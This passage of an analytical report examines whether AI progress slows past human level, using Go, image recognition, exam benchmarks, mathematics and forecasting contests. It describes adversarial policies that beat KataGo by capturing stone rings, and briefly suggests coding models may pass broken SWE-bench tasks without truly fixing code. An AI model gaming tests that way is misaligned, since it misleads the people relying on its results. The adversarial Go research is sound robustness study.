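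People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

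KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions like those in the attack. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new version. But after more training, the adversary won almost half its games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a new attack and a version of KataGo learned to stop it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that the transformer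 version was just short of superhuman when it searched 32,768 positions per move. The table shows how each version did against an adversary the researchers trained to beat it.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same program with far more search | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after the first repair | 4,096 | 47% |
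| KataGo in May 2024, after further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Each version learned to beat the attacks it had already met, but none could withstand every new one, even though most were variations on the same ring. To a person, the variations look alike and are equally easy to stop. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network, and Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid is more robust but still vulnerable.

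The adversary still won most of the games when KataGo searched 10 million positions instead of 4,096. That increase is more than eleven doublings, which in chess would be worth several hundred rating points. Searching 10 million positions takes KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The contest was arguably unfair, because no human champion has to play an opponent who has practised for years against a frozen copy of them, and champions might have blind spots too. But a champion who lost a large group this way would be on guard in the next game, and Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach beginners to avoid the trap. KataGo does not learn between games, and its developers have tried for years to teach it to do the same.

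It is also possible that Go programs are unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody in these studies tried the method on a leading chess engine.

Despite these results, the ratings are still a valid measure of average strength, because KataGo does beat the best people when they play normally. KataGo is superhuman in that sense, but it lacks some skills that good human players have, and a person can still beat it. Claims that a machine has passed human level usually rest on average results, which can improve for years while the machine keeps making a mistake that an amateur would avoid.

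### Why progress in games is easier

Games are better suited to training AI than most human work is. Their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate them perfectly. Practice requires only computing time, and the winner is always known. AlphaGo Zero and its successors learned entirely by playing against themselves, without human examples or grading.

This makes games good evidence against the idea that human-level ability is itself a barrier for machines. If it were, chess engines should have had trouble at around 2,900 points, and they did not. Games are much weaker evidence about tasks where people have to supply the data or judge the results, because that reliance on people might cause a slowdown and games don't have it.

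Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from training against itself. If a player never tries to capture a ring of its opponent's stones, its copy gets no practice at protecting one, and they can play millions of games without exposing the weakness.

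## Benchmarks with fixed answers

Outside games, most tests of AI compare a system's answers with a key that people wrote, and people often labelled the examples the system learned from. The clearest statement that progress slows past human level is about such tasks. In his guide for engineers, Ng writes that progress is "usually slower on problems where machines already surpass human-level performance" and faster while machines are catching up.

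### Why Ng expects a slowdown

Ng's rule is mainly about supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. While people are better than the program, they can help engineers improve it in three ways. They can label more examples accurately, as almost anyone can with pictures of cats. They can also see what went wrong. If a speech program writes "a pear of apples", an engineer notices at once that it didn't use the meaning of the sentence. Finally, people's error rate gives engineers a target. If people get 2% of examples wrong and the program gets 10% wrong, at least 8 percentage points of the program's errors are avoidable.

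Improving a program gets harder once it is more accurate than people. Labellers who are less accurate than the program teach it some of their mistakes. Engineers can no longer easily find examples that it clearly got wrong. Nobody knows how low the error could go, so a team can't tell whether another year of work would help.

The task itself can also limit progress. According to the lecture notes *Why human-level performance?* from Ng's course, accuracy rises quickly up to human level and then flattens as it approaches the limit set by irreducible error. People see and hear so well that they are often close to that limit already. If the irreducible error is 1% and people get 2% wrong, a program that matches them can improve by only one percentage point.

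The rule allows for exceptions. Ng imagines a speech recognition program that gets 8% of a set of noisy recordings wrong, while people get 10% wrong. If people are still better at following very fast speech, engineers can keep using human labels and judgement for those recordings. Progress should therefore slow gradually as such cases run out, rather than as soon as the program's average error rate falls below the human one.

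Ng bases the rule on experience and gives no measurements. His examples of tasks on which machines already outperform people include predicting film ratings and delivery times. Moods and traffic make some error in these predictions unavoidable, which could slow progress even if people could still help. The rule fits image recognition fairly well, but it has been less accurate for language models, which learn much of what they know by predicting text and can also train on problems whose answers a computer can check.

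### Image recognition after 2015

Olga Russakovsky and her colleagues, who organised the ImageNet contest, reported the 5.1% error rate for a trained person. That person was Andrej Karpathy, the better of two trained annotators, who classified 1,500 pictures. AI Impacts reports that GoogLeNet, a leading program of the time, got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. With a sample that size, chance could have moved Karpathy's result by about one percentage point in either direction. The program that passed him in 2015 had an error rate of 4.5%, within that margin.

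The table shows the error rate past that point. The last row is based on *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which gives 2017 as the year when programs made half as many errors as Karpathy.

| Year | Error with five guesses | Accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0.93 |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 1.71 |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 3.06 |
| 2017 | 2.55% or less | 97.45% or more | 3.64 or more |

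Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points a year up to 2015 and by about one a year over the next two years, a drop in pace of about four-fifths. Measured in log-odds, the pace fell by no more than about a third, from 0.42 a year to at least 0.29.

Accuracy on ImageNet's own labels can also overstate progress. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the test pictures. They collected suggested labels from a range of image classifiers and kept the original label wherever the classifiers all agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged which suggested labels were correct. When a leading classifier disagreed with the original label and only one of the two was correct, the classifier was by then correct more often than the label.

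The researchers then ranked the classifiers by their accuracy on the old labels, this time with one guess per picture. Each extra percentage point on the old labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new labels among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The 100% ceiling on accuracy does not explain the drop. If accuracy on both sets of labels had improved equally in log-odds, each extra point on the old labels would still have gone with about 0.8 points on the new ones.

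Much of the missing progress consisted of learning the labellers' habits. Most ImageNet pictures of a "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A program that picked one of the correct names at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which name ImageNet tends to use, which does not help them recognise objects. Real progress on ImageNet therefore slowed more than the raw scores suggest. Ng's point about labels explains why, since a program that is already more accurate than its labels does not get much better by agreeing with them more often.

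The record for reading comprehension is shorter. SuperGLUE is a set of language tests that includes questions about short texts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that programs passed human level on it within eighteen months of its release. Researchers then switched to harder tests, so SuperGLUE provides little evidence about the pace of progress beyond human level.

### Errors in the answer key

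Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's test pictures again, using seven annotators they had trained. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any category. Estimates vary with the method, and an earlier study listed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) put the share of wrong labels at about 20%.

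Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the rules before applying them, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. On difficult pictures where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators, the annotators accepted its answer, at least in part, about half the time, so neither people nor the model could have produced a reliable answer key alone.

Correcting the labels raised the scores of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points, but it raised the scores of language models that can process images by 5 to 6 points. The classifiers had probably learned the kinds of labeling mistakes ImageNet contains from their training data, and the language models had not. The old labels could therefore make a more general system look worse than it was.

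Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and a system never gives the key's answer to those, so all 30 are marked wrong. If the system also misses 20% of the other 970 questions, those 30 questions make up about 13% of its recorded errors. If it misses only 1% of the 970, they make up about 76%.

This also affects attempts to build a harder test from the questions that systems fail. ImageNet-Hard is a set of 10,980 pictures chosen this way, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of them have a wrong label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites a related finding that nearly half of the best classifiers' answers marked wrong were correct descriptions missing from the answer key.

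Written exams have the same problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that a manual check of 5,700 MMLU questions led to an estimate that 6.5% contain errors. Even a perfect system would therefore score only about 93.5%. Marking programs can also reject correct answers for trivial reasons. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of one that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

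### Where GPQA scores level off

There is better evidence about the quality of GPQA, the graduate-level science exam. One of its makers explains on NYU's website that they had experts answer questions written by other experts in the same field. Even after the makers discounted mistakes the experts admitted making, the experts agreed with the question's writer only 74% of the time, so up to 26% of the full set could be faulty.

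Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, 198 questions that passed a stricter filter. Either both experts agreed with the writer, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Several later checks suggest that few of these questions are faulty:

- For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts reviewed the questions again and marked seven as unreliable, or 3.5%.
- *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models converge on an answer that the key counts as wrong. Its method flagged 6 of 165 questions, but a well-designed wrong option produces the same pattern.
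- *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspect questions. One probably has a wrong answer in the key, one is ambiguous, and one merely lists the same wrong option twice.

If the seven unreliable questions were the only faulty ones, the limit would be about 96.5%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) instead estimated the limit by fitting S-shaped curves to the best scores up to December 2025. The curves levelled off at 92% for GPQA Diamond and 94% for MMLU.

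Models have already passed the fitted limit of 92%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a score of 95.45% for a Google model from February 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The fit used only eight data points, the last from when the record was close to 92%. With so few points, the estimated limit can easily land near the latest score. For HumanEval, a programming test, the same method gave an impossible limit of 104%. The MMLU figure is more believable, because it is close to the 93.5% implied by errors in the answer key.

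The Vals AI list also shows the pace on either side of the specialists' level, which two studies put at 70% and 81%.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 1.01 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 2.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | 3.04 |

Accuracy rose by 34 percentage points in the eleven months before o3 and by 11 in the ten months after. Measured in log-odds, it rose by 1.8 a year before o3 and about 1.7 a year after, so progress hardly slowed as models passed the specialists. But developers were also spending more each year, so each further gain may have become harder.

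Progress then stopped. On 1 September 2026 the February model was still first on the list, ahead of much newer models, and Vals AI no longer runs the test because scores have levelled off. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% means it got about seven questions wrong. The experts also marked seven questions as unreliable, but the match means little unless those are the questions the model got wrong.

Models can score above the limit set by faulty questions. GPQA's creator describes a physics question that experts could still answer by ruling out the other options, even though it contained wrong terminology and a wrong formula. He expects models to exceed the limit largely by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes, so a gain from 95% to 97% might have little to do with scientific ability.

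### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether scores level off in this way on other tests. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' own reports, and recorded properties such as age, size, format and whether the questions were public. They then measured how far the five best models could still be told apart. With *s*<sub>1</sub> as the best score, *s*<sub>5</sub> as the fifth best and SE as the standard error of the difference between them, their saturation index is:

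$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is 1 if the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The index for GPQA Diamond is about 0.97 if calculated from the Vals AI list.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate than others of a similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more likely to be saturated than those with open answers.

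The effect of size is partly built into the index. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap in scores counts for more. If GPQA had 10,000 questions instead of 198, the same scores would give an index of about 0.80. Developers have also had more time to tune their models to older tests, so the effect of age could come from tuning, real progress or both.

The study deliberately leaves out human performance because comparable human results often do not exist. It shows that nearly half of these tests can no longer separate the best models, but it does not show whether the scores levelled off near human level. The index can be high even when all the leading models do badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that such plateaus have ended before, when developers introduced new methods such as having models reason at length.

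### How good the human baselines are

A plateau near human level means little if nobody measured human level properly. Karpathy's human baseline on ImageNet is one person's score, and nobody spends years training to classify such pictures, as people do to play chess.

GPQA had far more people and a budget of about $120,000, but its human scores are still easy to misuse. Artificial Analysis lists an expert score of 65% next to its GPQA Diamond results. According to the GPQA maker, that figure is for the full set of questions, including those the filter later removed. The makers kept the questions that the expert checkers had answered correctly, so those experts' scores on GPQA Diamond are inflated. New experts would probably score lower, which may be why the two studies of specialists disagree.

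Tests in medicine can err in the other direction, by setting the human baseline too low. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which 21 doctors averaged 20% on 304 unusually difficult cases. The doctors were generalists and could not use search engines or ask colleagues, so an AI system can beat their score and still do worse than a hospital, where doctors can look things up and consult specialists.

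GPQA has a similar problem, because even two experts in the same subfield may know different things. A language model is trained on text from all the subfields, so it can beat each expert without understanding any one topic better. A panel of the question writers would get nearly everything right, so a score of 96% is well above a typical expert's but about the same as such a panel's.

### Contamination

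Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It scores 68%, so it appears to have passed experts who score 65%. Contamination can also make progress appear to slow. If a model quickly memorises the leaked answers and then has to solve the remaining questions, its score rises fast at first and slowly later, even though its ability may have grown steadily.

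The best evidence concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, models can often name the file containing the bug from the problem description alone, and they do this far better on the benchmark's projects than on others. By one estimate, leaked solutions and weak tests made success rates several times too high.

A successor, SWE-Bench Pro, also has problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models could not pass broken tasks, the maximum score would be about 70%. Either models are passing some tasks without properly repairing the code, or OpenAI's estimate is too high.

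GPQA Diamond seems to be less affected by memorisation. *VeRA* (2026) produced 871 variants of the benchmark's questions. Sixteen models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. This is only weak evidence that the models had not simply memorised the wording, because other language models checked the answers to the variants.

Keeping a test's questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers. However, developers can still train them on similar questions, and the test can't measure further improvement once models have mastered it. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturated about as often as public ones, but their sample had only four private tests.

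### Limits of the test and limits of the system

A plateau is probably caused by the test if different systems level off at about the same score and answer nearly all the valid questions correctly. GPQA Diamond meets both conditions, since leading models from several companies score between 93% and 96%. MMLU probably does too. Neither plateau is evidence that AI has reached a limit, and the GPQA Diamond plateau is well above the scores of individual specialists.

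On ImageNet, by contrast, the best classifiers of 2020 still got about 9% of the pictures wrong, even when scored against the labels that Beyer and colleagues collected. They had room to improve but were improving more slowly, so the slowdown was at least partly due to the systems and the way they learned. Of these cases, this one best supports Ng's rule, but the slowdown came from the quality of the labels, which can be better or worse than what a skilled person would achieve.

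Somebody has to know the answers to write the key for a test with fixed answers. Such a test can therefore show that a system beats any single expert, but it can't measure how far the system is ahead of all the question writers together, and better checking can't remove this limit. Good questions also get more expensive as AI systems improve. In Esposito and Zhang's model of the process, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best systems can do, and fewer and fewer people can write such questions. Their data on what these people earn come from micro1, whose platform supplies experts for this kind of work.

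Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests several ways around these limits. One is to use tasks that are still easy for people. When Epoch staff photographed the parts of an IKEA flat-pack and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears, the best models got about 40% right. Another is to use tasks with no maximum score, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible. A human result can serve as a reference point, and scores can keep rising after a system passes it.

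## Mathematics, forecasting and diagnosis: tasks scored by proof or by events

People can check some answers that nobody knew when the test began. A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, an election result settles a forecast, and a tissue sample can confirm a diagnosis. On such tasks, a system can score higher than the people who wrote or marked the test. If scores still level off near human level, the cause is more likely to be the task itself or the way AI systems learn than a faulty answer key.

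### From school competitions to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, scored out of 42 points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, a silver-medal score. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes, experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then ran for days. In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold-medal result. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit.

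FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. Its 50 research-level problems were written by professional mathematicians, and one problem can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch tests AI on 48 of them. The table combines Epoch's results with those in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The QbitAI article covers the first and last rows.

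| System | Share of Tier 4 solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in July 2025 | About 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The log-odds of the best score rose by 6.6 in about fourteen months, and more than half of that gain came after GPT-5.4 Pro. The last result is for a revised set of problems, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. If the revision corrected faulty problems, that alone would have raised scores somewhat.

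Leaked answers are another possible explanation, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 whose solutions Epoch withheld, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. The difference could be chance, and it may not hold for later models.

FrontierMath also shows how easily a temporary plateau can be mistaken for a permanent limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved only one problem that no other run had solved. More attempts with the same models were producing hardly any new solutions. This was a limit of those models, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of Tier 4.

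The writers of Tier 4 had to know the solutions, so the test still belongs partly with the exams that have an answer key. In 2026 AI went on to solve problems that had defeated everyone:

- On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.
- On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says when a map built from polynomials can be reversed.
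- On 20 November, Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859.
- On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. They show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix.
- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

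*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the first two dates, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the third. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) covers VP ≠ VNP, and *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) covers the last result.

These results rule out a ceiling at the level of the best human mathematicians, at least for finding proofs and counterexamples. AI systems do less well at other parts of the work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions in October. They judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and found the explanations generally weak.

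### Whether progress slowed at unsolved problems

AI systems were still improving on problems that experts can solve when they began to solve problems that nobody had solved, so the dates show no pause between the two stages. When the record on Tier 4 was 31%, The Decoder already mentioned reports that GPT-5 had solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The unit distance result came about four months before GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

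This order is not odd, because some unsolved problems are easier than some solved ones. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, writes that many of those solved by AI were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten, and that the solutions were simple changes to well-known methods. He makes an exception for a few problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

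Comparing one model's results on three tests gives a better idea of where the difficulty rises. The problems in First Proof come from mathematicians' own research, and their solutions were unpublished when the AI systems tried them. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the 68 problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 unsolved ones on his site. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

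| Test | What people had achieved | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The writers knew every answer | 97.6% |
| First Proof, October 2026 | Mathematicians had proved every result in at most 12 pages | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Nobody had solved any of the problems | 2 of 68 |

Bloom's choice of problems explains much of the drop in success rate from almost 98% to 3%, which looks like a barrier just above human level. He listed only problems that everyone who had tried them had failed to solve, so the human score on the list was zero. Any score above zero is better than what mathematicians had managed by August 2026.

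The Lean requirement also makes the test harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result. Its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so a model could have found the right idea and run out of money while writing the proof in Lean.

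Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and across all its attempts the model solved 5 of the 68 problems. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but its 172 attempts at the other 63 problems all failed. Success evidently depended much more on the problem than on luck. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

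People and AI have since made faster progress on the list. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, a quarter of the important unsolved problems Bloom had listed only months earlier. The count covers problems solved with or without AI, so it doesn't isolate what AI contributed, but a fixed list could eventually show whether the pace of AI changes.

### Why the pace is hard to measure

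The stages of progress in mathematics have no common unit. Converting scores to log-odds does not make an Olympiad point, a FrontierMath answer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis comparable. Going from 28 to 35 points at the Olympiad is a gain of 0.9 in log-odds, but it is not the same amount of progress as a gain of 0.9 on FrontierMath Tier 4.

Announced results are also a selected sample. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that companies announce their successes and not their failures. Ten announced solutions could come from twenty attempts or two thousand. Outsiders often don't know how much the attempts cost, how much mathematicians guided the AI, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

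One project did report all its attempts. It ran an AI system on 353 formal statements taken from Erdős's problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. A reader who saw only the nine solutions would not have known how often the system failed.

Repeated tests avoid this problem but are small. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best AI had solved six or seven of First Proof's ten problems. In October the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, two more than before. But a system with an 80% chance of solving each problem would get seven or fewer right in about a third of batches, and nine or ten in more than a third, so the rise could be chance. ProofCouncil's total cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888 between the two batches, which is harder to attribute to chance.

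The kind of problem also matters. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been on Erdős problems, and that mathematicians were asking what made these problems unusual. The results of November and December came from other areas, which makes it less likely that AI was only exploiting a feature of one collection. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof followed within about ten weeks.

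The record therefore shows that AI passed the best mathematicians at finding some proofs, with no sign of a slowdown when it did. It cannot establish that the pace was constant. Companies also put more money and computing power into mathematics during 2026, so each step may have been harder than the dates suggest.

### The argument that people are already near the limit

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people because the game rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. In many other tasks, chance decides part of the outcome, and the essay argues that people's error rates are already close to the lowest that chance allows.

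Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that AI capabilities in general are likely to keep increasing, and claim a limit only for particular tasks.

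The mathematics of forecast scores shows what such a limit would look like. The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is:

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If an event is 80% likely, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.16, and one who says 70% expects 0.17, which is only about 6% worse. When people are close to the limit, even a large improvement in judgement barely changes the score.

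But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. From the polls alone, a 60% chance for one candidate may be the best possible forecast, with an expected score of 0.24. A forecaster who also has reliable early counts from key districts might justifiably say 95%, with an expected score of less than 0.05. Some of what looks like chance is missing information, so an AI system that finds and reads more of it could beat the apparent limit without reasoning any better than people.

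It is also somewhat unclear what would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they are not sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that do not match how often the events happen). If AI beat people only by being better calibrated, the two sides could disagree about whether the lead was meaningful.

### What forecasting contests have found

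The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions about series such as stock prices and interest rates, and half from "market" questions about real-world events, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

An AI model from October 2024 had a Brier score of 0.117 (lower is better), and one from October 2025 had 0.102. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, or about a year of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

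In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

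Progress therefore did not slow as AI approached this level, although specialised systems with search tools may not be comparable with the single models behind the earlier trend. A system can also be statistically indistinguishable from this level without being equally good, because a noisy test cannot detect a small gap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported the same kind of tie for its own system in November 2025.

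Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. The company adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and did not work in the teams in which they do best. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

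Some AI systems also get good scores by copying. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the market's probability, the model submitted exactly that number on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compares each forecaster with the market probability it received. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market probability. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since 527 tests at the usual 5% standard would produce about 26 false winners. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

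If the best AI, the best people and the market all end up at about the same level of accuracy, that level may be close to the limit. A result from the US midterm elections suggests that the market had not reached the limit. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still undecided. A large part of the gap comes from Iowa, the only race where the two favoured different candidates. This is weak evidence, because there were only 16 races and a national swing affects many of them at once.

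### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest without a frozen human baseline. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that ten professional forecasters, whom the site selects for their record, and AI programs, or bots, had to answer the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

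For a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Average score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
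| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the source of the summer figure, describes the professionals' lead as far too small to be significant. But four individual professionals still ranked above every bot, down from nine in the spring.

This series is the closest thing in forecasting to a slowdown at human level. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. At that pace they would have led the professionals by several points in the summer, but they gained only one point and remained almost exactly level with them. A limit that applies to both bots and professionals would produce this pattern, but so could chance. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score alone runs from −4.9 to 2.4, and the questions change every season. Two seasons near zero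 are too few to show whether the bots have reached a limit or only paused.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August AI programs held first place and half of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

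Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with trained people on questions about world events but has not clearly beaten them. On dataset questions, where patience with numbers matters more, the institute thinks many systems probably outperform superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points to conditional questions, which the usual contests do not cover. One example is how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Parity on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, which are also harder to score because only one of the two conditions happens.

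### Persuasion

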